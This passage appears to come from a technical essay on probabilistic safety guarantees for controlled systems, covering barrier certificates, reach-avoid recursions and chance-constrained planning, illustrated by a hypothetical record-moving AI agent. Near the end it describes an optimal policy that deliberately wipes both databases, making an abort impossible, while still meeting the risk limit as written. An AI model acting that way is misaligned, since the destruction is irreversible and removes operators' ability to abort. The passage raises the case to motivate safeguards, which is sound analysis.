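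Every state in the set must meet the standard. The method of Abate and colleagues does not ensure this, because the system may move from the starting states it finds to other parts of the safe region where it is less likely to stay safe. Gao and colleagues therefore remove the states that fall short, recompute the probabilities for the smaller set, and repeat until no more states need to be removed.

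Every state left in the set meets the standard, so a system still inside after N steps again has a chance of at least ε of staying inside for the next N. The chance of lasting $k$ periods is therefore at least $\varepsilon^k$. For the heated room, Gao and colleagues calculate that the whole range from 23 to 28 °C is a 50-minute invariant set with probability 0.98. In 1,000 simulated runs that started at the cold edge, the average chance of falling below 23 °C was 1.5%. Over a day, or a little under 29 periods, the guarantee falls to about 56%. The true chance is probably much higher, because this calculation uses the worst possible starting point for every period.

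In the worked example, W and D together form a 900-step invariant set with probability 0.98 if the agent takes careful steps and repairs any damage. No policy can keep the agent in W and D forever, so they do not form an infinite-horizon invariant set at any positive probability. Adding S gives an infinite-horizon invariant set with probability 0.98, because the agent can stop immediately from W, and from D it can repair the damage and then stop.

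Gao and colleagues prove that an infinite-horizon set must contain a smaller set in which some controller can keep the system with probability one. This is the all-or-nothing result for systems with a choice of actions. Engineers can therefore build an infinite-horizon set by finding the smaller set and then adding every state from which one action leads into it with probability at least ε. From an added state, the system reaches the smaller set in one step with at least that probability and can then stay there forever.

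They demonstrate the infinite-horizon version on a robot in a four-by-four grid with obstacles and one cell that the robot never leaves once it enters. The robot drifts sideways on a fifth of its attempts to drive forward. Their method finds the positions and orientations from which the robot can avoid the obstacles forever with probability at least 0.9. The cell it never leaves corresponds to S in the worked example.

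Another of their infinite-horizon examples depends heavily on how they model the noise. For a two-dimensional system, they use Gaussian noise in the finite-horizon calculation but truncate it at 1.5 standard deviations in the infinite-horizon one. Without truncation, the noise in at least one coordinate would exceed this limit on about a quarter of steps. An infinite-horizon guarantee based on the truncated noise would mean little for a system with the original noise.

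### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate bounds the risk without calculating the probability of every possible run. It is a function $B$ that gives each state a non-negative number, with a value of at least 1 on every unsafe state. If the average value of $B$ after one step is never higher than its value before the step, then a system starting in state $x_0$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{ever unsafe}) \le B(x_0).$$

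To see why, suppose we freeze each run when it first becomes unsafe. The average of $B$ over all runs never rises above its starting value, $B(x_0)$. Since $B$ is at least 1 on every frozen run and never negative, the fraction of frozen runs can never exceed $B(x_0)$.

Engineers first used barrier certificates for systems without randomness and later extended them to random ones. Tkachev and Abate use the same idea but call the certificates excessive functions. They use a theorem from a 1967 book by Harold Kushner, which requires $B$ to satisfy the averaging condition only where $B$ is below the threshold. Engineers can therefore ignore what the system would do after becoming unsafe.

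For the agent that repairs once and then stops, a certificate can assign 1 to L, 0 to S, and 0 to W after a repair, since the agent then stops without risk. It assigns 0.0104 to D and to W before any damage. From D, the average value after one repair attempt is $0.01 + 0.04\times0.0104$, which is again 0.0104. From W before any damage, a careful step leads either back to W or to D, and both have the value 0.0104. The average value never rises, so the lifetime risk is at most 1.04%.

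An agent that repairs and carries on has a lifetime risk of 100%, so any certificate with a non-rising average must be at least 1 in both W and D and is useless. It can still have a certificate for a limited time. If the average may rise by at most $c$ per step, the bound becomes

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps}) \le B(x_0) + cT.$$

This condition holds with $c = 0.001\times0.0104$ if $B$ is 0 in W, 0.0104 in D and 1 in L. Here $c$ is the one-in-96,000 risk of a careful step. Starting in W, the bound is $cT$, so a 5% budget again allows 4,800 steps.

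A valid certificate may give a bound far above the true risk. In the system with fading noise, suppose $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both one half. Then $x^2$ falls by half on average at each step, so it is a valid certificate for staying between −1 and 1. If the system starts at 0.1, $x^2$ bounds the risk of ever leaving the interval at 1%. But $x^4$ also falls on average, to 62.5% of its value, and it lowers the bound to 0.01%. The average of $x^6$ rises, so it is not a valid certificate.

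### Exact conditions and the difficulty of computing them

In principle, the true probability of ever becoming unsafe is always a certificate, and it has the smallest possible value. It is non-negative, equals 1 on the unsafe states, and keeps the same average from one step to the next. The lifetime risk from a state is therefore at most 5% exactly when some certificate has a value of at most 0.05 there. The same holds for a fixed horizon if the certificate may change with the number of steps left.

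Recent work has built on this kind of exact characterisation. Among the papers that Wu and colleagues review, Bai Xue (2026) gives barrier-like conditions that are both sufficient and necessary for safety and for reach-avoid problems. Chen, Li and Yin (2025) construct certificates using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a run. Conditions of this kind guarantee that a certificate exists, but writing down the exact one amounts to solving the original problem.

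In practice, engineers search a limited family of functions, such as polynomials up to a given degree, so a failed search does not show that the system is unsafe. Even a successful search may find only part of the largest invariant set. In a predator-and-prey model, Wu and colleagues found a robust invariant set that covered 65.6% of the safe region, and a second search, which still required safety under every disturbance, enlarged it to 79.8%. Their searches for invariant sets took at most a few seconds on each of nine test systems, but they handle only systems described by polynomials, and the largest test system had six dimensions.

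For continuous systems in general, the harder question is whether an invariant set exists at all. Tkachev and Abate report that no general automatic procedure can find absorbing sets exactly. If the transition probabilities are known only approximately, a calculation can sometimes prove that a safe set contains no absorbing subset, but cannot prove that it contains one. Any other method for unlimited horizons must also determine whether such a subset exists, because that determines whether the lifetime probability is zero. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, lists computing absorbing sets, even approximately to a chosen precision, as an open problem.

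Gao and colleagues show that their bound on the error from dividing a continuous system into a grid grows in proportion to the number of steps. A fine enough grid keeps this bound small over any fixed horizon, but no grid does so over an unlimited one.

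## Calculating the chance of reaching safety when the odds are known

Risks too small to measure hardly matter over a limited run. If designers know the probabilities in the model, they can calculate the highest possible chance of staying safe, or of reaching a safe state in time, by working backwards from the end of the run.

*Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Amin, Abate and colleagues, 2006) set out a method for calculating the probability that a system stays safe, and Abate and colleagues developed it further in 2008. The method scores each step of a run 1 if the system is in the safe set and 0 if it is not, and multiplies the scores. The product is 1 for a run that is safe throughout and 0 for any other run, so its average over all runs is the probability of staying safe. Choosing actions to maximize this probability is an optimal control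 problem, and engineers already had methods for solving those.

Most optimal control problems add the scores from each step instead of multiplying them. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* that sums are a poor fit for many tasks. If the record-moving agent kept the records safe for 99 steps and lost them on the hundredth, addition would give it 99 points out of 100, while multiplication would give it zero.

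### Working backwards from the end

Let $V_n(s)$ be the best possible chance of staying in a set $A$ for $n$ more steps, starting from state $s$. It is 0 for every state outside $A$. For a state in $A$, it is 1 when no steps are left, and otherwise

$$V_n(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{n-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. If the state is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

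This recursion finds the best policy for the whole run even though it compares actions for only one step at a time. After its first action, the controller is in some state $s'$ with $n-1$ steps left. Its chance of reaching safety from there is at most $V_{n-1}(s')$, and it achieves that chance by following the best policy from $s'$. Remembering past states and actions does not help, because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

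In the worked example, take $A$ to be W and D, so that the question is how long the agent can keep working without losing the records. (If $A$ included S, the best policy from W would be to stop at once, with a chance of 1.) With one step left, the value is 1 in W, because a careful step leads to W or D, and 0.99 in D, because one repair in a hundred ends in L. With two steps left, the values are

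$$V_2(W) = 0.999 + 0.001 \times 0.99 = 0.99999, \qquad V_2(D) = 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.99 = 0.9896.$$

After 900 rounds of this arithmetic, the value is 0.991 in W and 0.980 in D.

The threshold safe set at level $p$ consists of the starting states whose best probability is at least $p$. Over 900 steps, it contains W and D at level 0.98, only W at 0.99, and neither at 0.995. A single backward calculation gives the set for every level.

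*Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) distinguishes states from which some policy meets the threshold from states from which every policy does. To find the latter, the calculation takes the smallest value over the actions instead of the largest. With S now included in $A$, a record-moving agent that always chose the most dangerous action would lose the records in about two-thirds of 1,000-step runs that start in W. The paper also shows that the best chance of reaching a set equals one minus the lowest chance of staying outside it, so the same program can solve both kinds of problem.

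### Two heating problems

Amin and colleagues applied the method to a thermostat that switches one heater on and off. Each command takes effect within a minute with probability 0.8. They calculated the best chance of keeping the room within a given range for 600 minutes, starting from a random temperature in that range. This chance was 0.991 for 70 to 80 °F, 0.978 for 72 to 78 °F, and 0.802 for 74 to 76 °F. In the narrowest range, no starting temperature gave a chance above about 0.86.

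These figures do not fit the paper's stated noise level, a standard deviation of 1 °F per minute. With that much noise, even a controller aiming exactly for 75 °F would miss the 74 to 76 °F range about 32% of the time, so its chance of staying within it for 600 minutes would be practically zero. Either a printed parameter or the calculation must be wrong, so it is safer to read the probabilities as an illustration than as results.

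The best policy also changed as the end of the run approached. With the heater off and one minute to go, it switched the heater on only near the bottom of the range, while earlier in the run it did so at temperatures well inside the range.

The two-room problem that Abate and colleagues solved in 2008 is harder, because at most one heater can be on. Both rooms must stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours, in 60 steps of ten minutes, while it is 6 °C outside. At 20 °C each room loses about 0.23 °C per step, and a heater adds 0.8 °C to one room or 0.93 °C to the other, so a heater has to run more than half the time. The random disturbance has a standard deviation of about 0.24 °C per step. A command to change mode works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1, and puts the system in the wrong mode with probability 0.1.

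Abate and colleagues calculated the threshold safe sets for levels from 0.5 to 0.97. The sets shrink as the level rises and are lopsided because the rooms tend to cool. In simulated runs under the best policy, most temperatures moved towards the middle of the range, and the runs that left it had started near the edge. The best rule for choosing a heater was almost the same at every step except the last few, so a controller that used the first step's rule throughout would do nearly as well and would only need to store one table instead of 60.

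### The time allowed for an abort

An abort has to reach a safe state, which calls for a slightly different recursion. *Automatica* published it in 2010 in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010). Let $R_n(s)$ be the best reach-avoid probability from state $s$ with $n$ steps left. It is 1 in the target and 0 in the forbidden states, whatever $n$ is. In every other state it is 0 when no steps are left, and otherwise

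$$R_n(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, R_{n-1}(s').$$

The two recursions differ mainly in their starting values. When time runs out, a system that must stay in a set has succeeded if it is still there, whereas an abort has failed if it has not reached the target.

When the record-moving agent has to abort from D with one step left, its best chance is the 0.9 it gets by stopping at once. With more steps left, repairing is better:

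$$R_2(D) = 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.9 = 0.986, \qquad R_3(D) = 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.986 = 0.98944.$$

| Steps left | Best chance from W | Best chance from D | Best action in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | stop at once |
| 2 | 1 | 0.986 | repair |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98944 | repair |
| No limit | 1 | 0.98958 | repair |

Each step after the first closes 96% of the remaining gap to the limit, so most of the benefit of adding steps comes from the second. At a required probability of 0.98, D is abortable only if the abort has at least two steps.

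A fixed deadline makes the set of abortable states shrink during the run. Suppose the old database goes offline at a known time, and the records must be in S by then. One step before the deadline, D is no longer abortable at 0.98. Abate and colleagues show that the recursion for staying in a set still works if the set changes from step to step, as long as each round of the calculation uses the set for that step. An agent in W with two steps left should stop, because one more careful step would carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving in D too late for a repair.

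### Staying abortable for the whole run

Together, the two recursions give the stronger guarantee that the system stays abortable throughout a run. Engineers choose a required probability and a time limit for the abort, and the reach-avoid recursion finds the states from which an abort meets both. Those states become the set $A$ in the recursion for staying in a set, which gives the probability that the system never leaves them during the run.

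The table shows the results for an agent that starts in W and works for 1,000 steps, counting both careful steps and repairs.

| Required chance of a successful abort | Time allowed | Abortable working states | Chance of staying abortable for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1 step | W | 37% |
| 0.98 | 2 steps | W and D | 99.0% |
| 0.99 | any | W | 37% |

Allowing the abort one more step raises the chance from 37% to 99.0%, although the agent behaves the same way while it works. Raising the requirement from 0.98 to 0.99 undoes the gain. The agent loses the records in only about 1% of these runs, even where the chance is low. The first and last rows have low figures because they count D as a failure, even though the agent can nearly always repair the damage.

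When D counts as abortable, the guarantee holds for an abort at any moment, including one an operator chooses after watching the run so far. The chance that the agent is still in an abortable state at that moment is at least 99.0%, and the abort then succeeds with probability at least 98%, so the chance of a safe end is at least 97.0%. This figure is cautious because it treats every abort as if it began in D. If the abort comes after exactly 1,000 steps, the true chance is about 99.0%, since the agent is in D only about one step in a thousand.

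### What the calculation costs

The tables for the worked example take seconds to fill in, but the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million, and six need a trillion. Kariotoglou and colleagues note that continuous actions also need their own grid. *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, by Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, puts the practical limit of such grids at about four continuous variables.

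Models with only yes-or-no facts grow in the same way. A model of an AI agent with 30 such facts can have more than a billion states. Limits on past behaviour make the model larger still. Abate and colleagues suggest adding a counter to the state to cap the number of times the heaters switch. To make the record-moving agent stop after its fourth repair, designers would need a separate copy of W and D for each number of repairs so far.

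A grid also introduces an error, which Abate, Katoen and colleagues bound for systems without control inputs in *A two-step scheme for approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*. They divide the safe set into cells, represent each cell by one point, and calculate the chance of staying safe in the resulting finite model. The error is at most $NK\delta$, where $N$ is the number of steps, $\delta$ is the width of the largest cell, and $K$ is a constant that grows with the size of the safe set and with how sharply the transition probabilities change between neighbouring states. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires cells half as wide to keep the same bound.

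Engineers can allow for this error by setting a higher threshold on the grid than they want for the real system. If the error is at most 0.01 and they want a probability of 0.95, they keep only the cells with a computed probability of at least 0.96. Every state they keep then has a true probability of at least 0.95, though they may discard some states whose true probability is almost 0.97.

The bound can require a very fine grid. With the noise and temperature range of the two-room problem and a fixed schedule of heater commands, it requires cells less than a millionth of a degree wide to guarantee an error within 0.01 over 60 steps. The bound is conservative, so a much coarser grid is probably accurate enough, but it would not have this guarantee.

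Kariotoglou and colleagues instead use linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a quantity subject to linear constraints. They require a function that equals 1 on the target and, in each other safe state, is at least as large as its average value after any action. Every such function is at least as large as the best reach-avoid probability, and the smallest one equals that probability. In the worked example with no time limit, the value in W must be at least 1, since stopping leads to S. The value $d$ in D must satisfy $d \ge 0.9$ and $d \ge 0.95 + 0.04d$, so the smallest possible $d$ is about 0.98958.

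For continuous systems, the method approximates the best probability of reaching safety using only weighted sums of chosen functions. Its answer is therefore at or above the true value, whereas an abort guarantee needs a lower bound. A result of 0.97 shows that a state is not abortable at 0.98, but if the result is 0.99, the true probability could still be below 0.98. The method also checks the constraints only at randomly sampled points, so even the upper bound has a small chance of being wrong. Simulating the policy that the method produces would give a more useful figure, because the best policy must do at least as well as any particular one.

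A guarantee needs a lower bound on the chance of success. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Xue, 2024) gives conditions, similar to those for barrier certificates, that bound the reach-avoid probability over a fixed horizon from above and below. These conditions apply to systems with no choice of actions, so engineers would have to choose an abort procedure before checking it. Researchers are still working on alternatives to grids. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) concerns certificates for a whole set of starting states, and *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the same kind of problem.

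All these methods need accurate information about the system. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) warns that designers may overestimate the chance of success if they wrongly assume the controller knows the state exactly. A record-moving agent that failed to notice the damage in D would stop as if it were in W and lose the records 10% of the time instead of 1.04%.

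The probabilities must also be correct. If 2% of repairs led to L instead of 1%, and 94% led to W, the best chance of reaching safety from D would be $0.94/0.96$, or 0.979, so D would not be abortable at 0.98 no matter how much time the abort had. Designers who have only logs or samples must estimate the probabilities and allow for the uncertainty.

### Playing against an adversary

When designers cannot assign probabilities to some influence on the system, they can treat it as the move of an opponent. In the game that Ding and colleagues analyse, the controller chooses an action $a$, an adversary who has seen that action chooses a disturbance $d$ from an allowed range, and chance decides the rest. The recursion becomes

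$$R_n(s) = \max_{a} \min_{d} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a, d)\, R_{n-1}(s').$$

Ding and colleagues prove that, if the allowed actions and disturbances form compact sets and the probabilities vary continuously with them, some policy achieves at least this value against every adversary strategy. Letting the adversary see the controller's action first is a cautious assumption. If both chose at the same time, the controller might do better by randomizing its actions, but the calculation would be harder.

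A one-step example from their paper shows how much a disturbance can lower the chance of reaching a target. The state is a number $v$, and the next state is $2v + a + d$ plus random noise spread evenly between −1 and 1. The controller chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $d$, each between −1 and 1. The target is the range from −¼ to ¼. If $v$ starts between ¼ and ½, the controller can cancel the $2v$ exactly. The adversary then chooses 1 or −1, which spreads the next state evenly between 0 and 2 or between −2 and 0. The chance of landing in the target is one in eight, compared with one in four without a disturbance. If $v$ starts at ⅝, the adversary can reduce the chance to zero, while without a disturbance it would still be one in four.

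Ding and colleagues also apply the method to two aircraft that must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. Each flies at 6 nautical miles per minute and can go straight or turn left or right. The wind is random, and the other pilot, whose intentions are unknown, is treated as an adversary. The grid has 121 × 81 × 73 points, about 715,000, for the relative position and heading of the aircraft. They calculate the worst-case chance of a conflict over two and a half minutes, in steps of 15 seconds. Where this chance is below 1%, the controlled aircraft can avoid a conflict with probability at least 99% whatever the other pilot does. The policy generally flies straight when the aircraft are far apart and turns when they come close to the 1% boundary. A computer can do the whole calculation beforehand from a wind forecast, so the aircraft only has to look up its manoeuvre in a table. The 99% figure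 is an approximation, and Ding and colleagues leave for later work the proof that results on a grid converge to the true values of the game.

Suppose the designers of the record-moving agent are unsure of the repair probabilities and let an adversary move up to two percentage points of each repair's probability from W to L. The worst-case chance of a successful abort from D is then 0.966 within two steps and 0.969 with no step limit, compared with 0.986 and 0.990 before. D is no longer abortable at the 0.98 threshold, and the chance of staying abortable for 1,000 steps falls from 99.0% to 37%. If the operators lower the threshold to 0.95, D is again abortable within two steps, and the chance of staying abortable rises to 96.9% even against the adversary.

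## Planning under a limit on total risk

The record-moving agent is most likely to reach safety if it stops immediately in W, but then it moves no records. Operators want the work done, preferably quickly, with the chance of loss below a stated limit. Engineers write such a limit as a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the method to a 1958 paper on planning for heating oil.

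### One limit for each step, or one for the whole run

A chance constraint can apply to each step separately or to the run as a whole. The second kind is a joint chance constraint:

$$\Pr(\text{safe at step } t) \ge 1-\delta \ \text{ for each } t, \qquad \Pr(\text{safe at every step}) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Suppose the operators of the record-moving agent allow at most a 1% chance that it is in D at each step. An agent that takes fast steps and repairs any damage meets this limit, because its probability of being in D at any given step is at most $0.009/0.96$, or 0.94%. Yet 57% of its 100-step runs enter D at least once.

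L is different because the system cannot leave L once it enters. The chance of being in L at the last step is therefore the chance of having lost the records at any time, so a limit on that one probability covers the whole run. A cap on the risk added by each step doesn't limit the total in the same way. A fast step adds 0.11%, well below a cap of 1%, but a thousand fast steps lose the records in about two-thirds of runs.

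Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, explain why engineers still use per-step limits on risk. Many systems have no chance of staying safe forever, so a controller that runs indefinitely could never satisfy a joint limit on total risk. The paper argues that the joint limit is generally more meaningful for a run of fixed length.

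A plan can also have separate joint limits for different kinds of failure. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a small automated aircraft whose passengers accept a 1% chance of missing a stop on their route but only a 0.0001% chance of flying into a storm or a no-fly zone. Operators of the record-moving agent could likewise set one limit for losing the records and a looser one for finishing late.

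Joint limits are hard to compute with because the probability of staying safe at every step depends on how all the steps vary together. Geng and Xie report that finding the best decision under such a limit is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Planners therefore usually replace the joint limit with a set of simpler ones.

### Spending risk where it buys most

By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. This gives a simple way to split a total risk limit Δ, which is to give each condition $i$ an allowance $\delta_i$. If each condition $i$ fails with probability at most $\delta_i$, and the allowances add up to no more than Δ, the plan meets the joint limit.

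Any split that adds up to Δ is valid, so the planner can choose the split along with the actions. Ono and Williams introduced this idea, called risk allocation, in 2008. Ono and colleagues illustrate it with a racing driver who must reach the goal quickly with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. The driver does better by going close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and staying well clear on the straights, where going close gains nothing, than by keeping the same distance all the way round.

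Suppose the record-moving agent has 1,680 batches to move, each in one careful or one fast step, and the limit on loss is 5%. A fast step saves an hour on each of the 30 urgent batches, which customers are waiting for, and a minute on each of the others.

An equal split gives each step 0.003%, which again allows only careful steps. The agent's total risk would be 1.75%, leaving 3.25 percentage points of the limit unused. If the planner instead gives larger allowances to the urgent batches, the agent can take 30 fast steps there. These use 3.28% and leave 1.72%, just enough for the remaining 1,650 careful steps, and the agent saves 30 hours. Taking the 30 fast steps on ordinary batches would carry the same risk but save only half an hour.

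### From a probability to a safety margin

For a vehicle or a process that bell-curve noise disturbs, each separate limit becomes an ordinary constraint on the plan. Suppose a vehicle's position must not exceed $g$, the position of a wall. The plan puts it at $\bar{y}$, and the actual position varies around $\bar{y}$ in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a bell-curve quantity lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its average. The vehicle stays on the right side of the wall with probability $\Phi((g-\bar{y})/\sigma)$. This is at least $1-\delta$ exactly when

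$$\bar{y} \le g - \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

This condition is deterministic, so the planner moves the wall inwards by a margin and then plans as if there were no noise. The margin is 2.33 standard deviations for a 1% risk, 3.09 for 0.1% and 3.72 for 0.01%.

A tenfold cut in risk adds only about 0.7 standard deviations to the required margin, so a planner can reduce risk on the straights and allow more at corners. For example, if a car passes a wall in ten steps with a total risk limit of 1% and a standard deviation of half a metre, an equal split gives each step 0.1% and a margin of 1.55 metres. Giving the two corner steps 0.4% each and the other eight 0.025% each keeps the total at 1%. The margin then shrinks to 1.33 metres at the corner and grows to 1.74 metres elsewhere.

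The margin also depends on how far the noise has accumulated. If a position receives an independent push at each step and nothing corrects it, its standard deviation is ten times as large after 100 steps as after one. If the controller halves the error at each step, the standard deviation never exceeds 1.16 times that of a single push. Ono and colleagues build such a correction into their plans and set aside part of the risk budget for errors that need more correction than the motors can deliver.

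The same calculation can be used for an abort, with the edge of the abortable states as the wall. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in a pilot's airspeed reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 knots. To be 99.9% sure that the aircraft has not passed V1, the pilot must begin to stop by the time the reading is 6.2 knots below V1. This margin depends on the bell curve being accurate more than three standard deviations from the average, where few measurements fall. If large errors are more common than the curve predicts, the margin is too small.

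### What Boole's inequality gives away

Under Boole's inequality, a plan may be safer than the operators asked for and perform worse as a result. The more the failures overlap, the more of the allowed risk goes unused, from none if they never coincide to most of it if they always do. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to having no overlap.

The worked example supports them. The plan with 30 fast steps has a true risk of 4.88%, and the unused 0.12 percentage points would allow one more fast step.

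*An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) reports a test with a much worse result. Two masses joined by a spring had to stay on one side of a line for 20 steps of half a second, with a required probability of 0.8. The plan based on Boole's inequality kept them there in 97.8% of 10,000 simulated runs, so it used only about a tenth of the allowed risk. Boole's inequality adds up the risks of all the steps, and a mass that has crossed the line is probably still across it at the next step, so the same crossing is counted more than once. Li and colleagues propose a tighter approximation, which kept the masses in place in 91.1% of runs and achieved a lower value of the cost function. It took longer to compute, nearly three times as long in a second example based on an aircraft.

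Schmid and colleagues avoid Boole's inequality in order to find out what the best possible policy would achieve. They extend the state with a yes-or-no variable that records whether the run has been safe so far. This at most doubles the number of states, and it lets a backward calculation handle the joint limit. The calculation adds a penalty λ once if the run has ever been unsafe and finds the policy with the lowest expected total of cost and penalty. The computer then raises λ if that policy is not safe enough and lowers it if the policy is safer than necessary.

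The required probability of safety sometimes falls between those of two policies. If 90% is required, and one policy is safe in 88% of runs and the other in 92%, the controller can toss a fair coin before the run to choose a policy and follow it throughout, which meets the requirement exactly. Schmid and colleagues prove that a mixture of two policies is always enough.

The test case is a unicycle, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at a constant speed and chooses only its direction. The objective penalizes its distance from the centre of a square at each of 20 steps, and random pushes may drive it into a forbidden area. The method is compared with an earlier one that uses Boole's inequality and counts the penalty for entering the forbidden area again at every step the vehicle spends there.

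| Problem | Required probability of staying safe | Cost with Boole's inequality | Cost with the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two masses (Li and colleagues) | 0.6 | 730 | 598 |
| Two masses (Li and colleagues) | 0.8 | 788 | 696 |
| Unicycle, first layout (Schmid and colleagues) | 0.9 | 7,580 | 7,260 |
| Unicycle, second layout (Schmid and colleagues) | 0.6 | 5,822 | 4,122 |

In the first unicycle layout the gap in cost is only about 4%, but this understates the effect of Boole's inequality. Schmid and colleagues tuned both policies until each was actually safe in 90% of runs, so the earlier method's cost was not raised by being safer than required. In the second layout, the earlier method's cost was 41% higher. There the forbidden area covers the centre, where costs are lowest, and the earlier method also used Boole's inequality to judge whether its policy was safe enough. The gap closes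 as the required safety approaches 1, if the system can reach that level, so the inequality raises cost less under strict limits than under lax ones.

Penalizing every unsafe step by λ can favour the more dangerous policy. In an example by Schmid and colleagues, one policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps and staying unsafe, and another has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. The expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so the method picks the second policy however large λ is.

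This bias is strongest for a lost state, because an early loss counts again at every later step. After $k$ careful steps, the record-moving agent is in L with probability about $0.0000104k$. A planner that adds up these probabilities step by step reaches a 5% limit just after 97 steps. Adding up the probabilities of *entering* L instead counts each loss only once, so the same limit allows 4,800 careful steps.

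### When the best plan breaks the limit on purpose

In the unicycle test, a vehicle following the optimal policy that strayed into the forbidden area often kept going through it. Once a run counts as unsafe, further violations add no penalty, so the policy only minimizes cost. Schmid and colleagues point out that the best policy may also steer the system into an unsafe state, because a 90% safety requirement allows violations in 10% of runs, and the policy uses them where staying safe would add the most cost.

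The fishery example comes close to the problem of a lost state. The controller chooses how much to fish over 100 steps and must keep at least 13 units of fish with probability 0.75. Below that level the stock almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. When the stock nears collapse, the optimal policy catches whatever remains. The method that penalizes each unsafe step protects the stock until near the end, then deliberately wipes it out. The optimal policy catches 130 units and the penalty method catches 122, both at 75% safety.

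Schmid and colleagues call such policies potentially controversial. They say their formulation suits tasks that restart many times from the same state and in which a constraint no longer matters after the first violation. A constraint that protects the ability to abort meets neither condition, because operators cannot restart from L, and a system that has left the abortable states but could still return to them needs a good controller even more than before.

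Suppose the operators require a 99% chance of a successful abort, so that only W counts as abortable. Once the agent enters D, the run has already broken the constraint. Stopping at once and repairing are then equally acceptable under the constraint, although stopping at once loses the records 10% of the time and repairing loses them 1% of the time. If stopping at once has a better objective value, the optimal policy does that.

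A planner can also break the constraint from the start. Suppose none of the 1,680 batches is urgent, a careful step takes two minutes and a fast one takes one, and the planner must minimize the expected working time with at most a 5% chance of loss. With careful steps only, the job takes 56 hours and has a 1.7% risk of loss. Using the spare risk on 30 fast steps saves half an hour. Now suppose the agent can also wipe both databases, which ends the job immediately. If it did this at the start of 3.3% of runs, chosen at random, the total risk would still be 5% and the average saving would be 1.9 hours, so the planner would choose this over the fast steps.

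No operator wants this, but the policy satisfies the constraint as written. The same could happen with any objective whose value an abort would lower, such as one that gives no credit for unfinished work. The policy would then score higher by making an abort impossible, and the limit would only control how often it did so.

Two additional rules would block these results in the example. The first caps the risk of any single action at, say, 0.2%, which permits fast steps but not wiping the databases. A per-step limit is therefore useful alongside a joint limit, though inadequate by itself. The second makes the controller switch to the safest abort policy as soon as it leaves the abortable states, however slow or expensive that policy is. Both rules make the plan slower or more expensive than the mathematical optimum.

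### Re-planning without renewing the budget

Controllers usually replan as they go. In model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. Replanning helps it respond to surprises, but applying the risk limit then requires care.

Suppose the record-moving agent plans 100 steps at a time and each plan has its own 5% limit. A plan may then contain 45 fast steps and 55 careful ones. Each plan meets its limit, but after ten such plans the chance of having lost the records is 39%. For the 5% limit to cover the whole run, each new plan can use only the risk that earlier plans left unused. After the first plan, that is 0.02 percentage points, enough for 20 careful steps.

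After 30 fast steps without damage, the agent's state is no worse than at the start, but the risk of those steps still counts toward the 5% limit. The limit covers all the runs that could have happened, including those that failed during the 30 steps. If the agent got its risk back whenever it survived, it could go on taking fast steps until it lost the records. It can safely reclaim only the risk that it planned to take and did not. If an urgent batch turns out to be empty, for example, its 0.11 points are available for another.

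An agent that remembers how much risk it has taken may still use its risk budget poorly. The agent in this example uses nearly all of its budget on the first 100 steps because it plans no further ahead. It also needs to estimate how much work remains, so that it can reserve enough risk for it. Some shields keep a running account of this kind.

Recent work has made it easier to change the risk allocation during a run. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) simulates a vehicle that must reach a target, stay inside a region and, in one case, avoid an obstacle. At every step, the controller reallocates the risk over the next ten steps and picks one of 125 prepared rules for correcting errors. It also incurs a penalty for the risk it takes. The vehicle took shorter routes past the obstacle when the penalty was low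 and kept further away when it was ten times as high.

Choosing the rule and the risk together is hard to compute, because each margin is the product of one term that depends on the rule and one that depends on the risk. Barbosa and Löfberg replace the curves that cause the difficulty with approximations that standard software can handle. In the example with the obstacle, their fastest version averaged 0.35 seconds per plan, while trying all 125 rules in turn took 224 seconds. If the model's unit of time is a second, each step lasts a tenth of a second, so even the fastest version is too slow to control the vehicle in real time.

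The controller limits the total risk to 15% over the next ten steps, but each new plan starts with the full 15%. Even if the controller finished each plan before making the next, ten plans in a row could have a combined risk of 80%. It actually re-plans after every step, and the limit allows each plan to put most of its 15% on its first step. The penalty on risk makes this unlikely but does not bound the total risk across plans.

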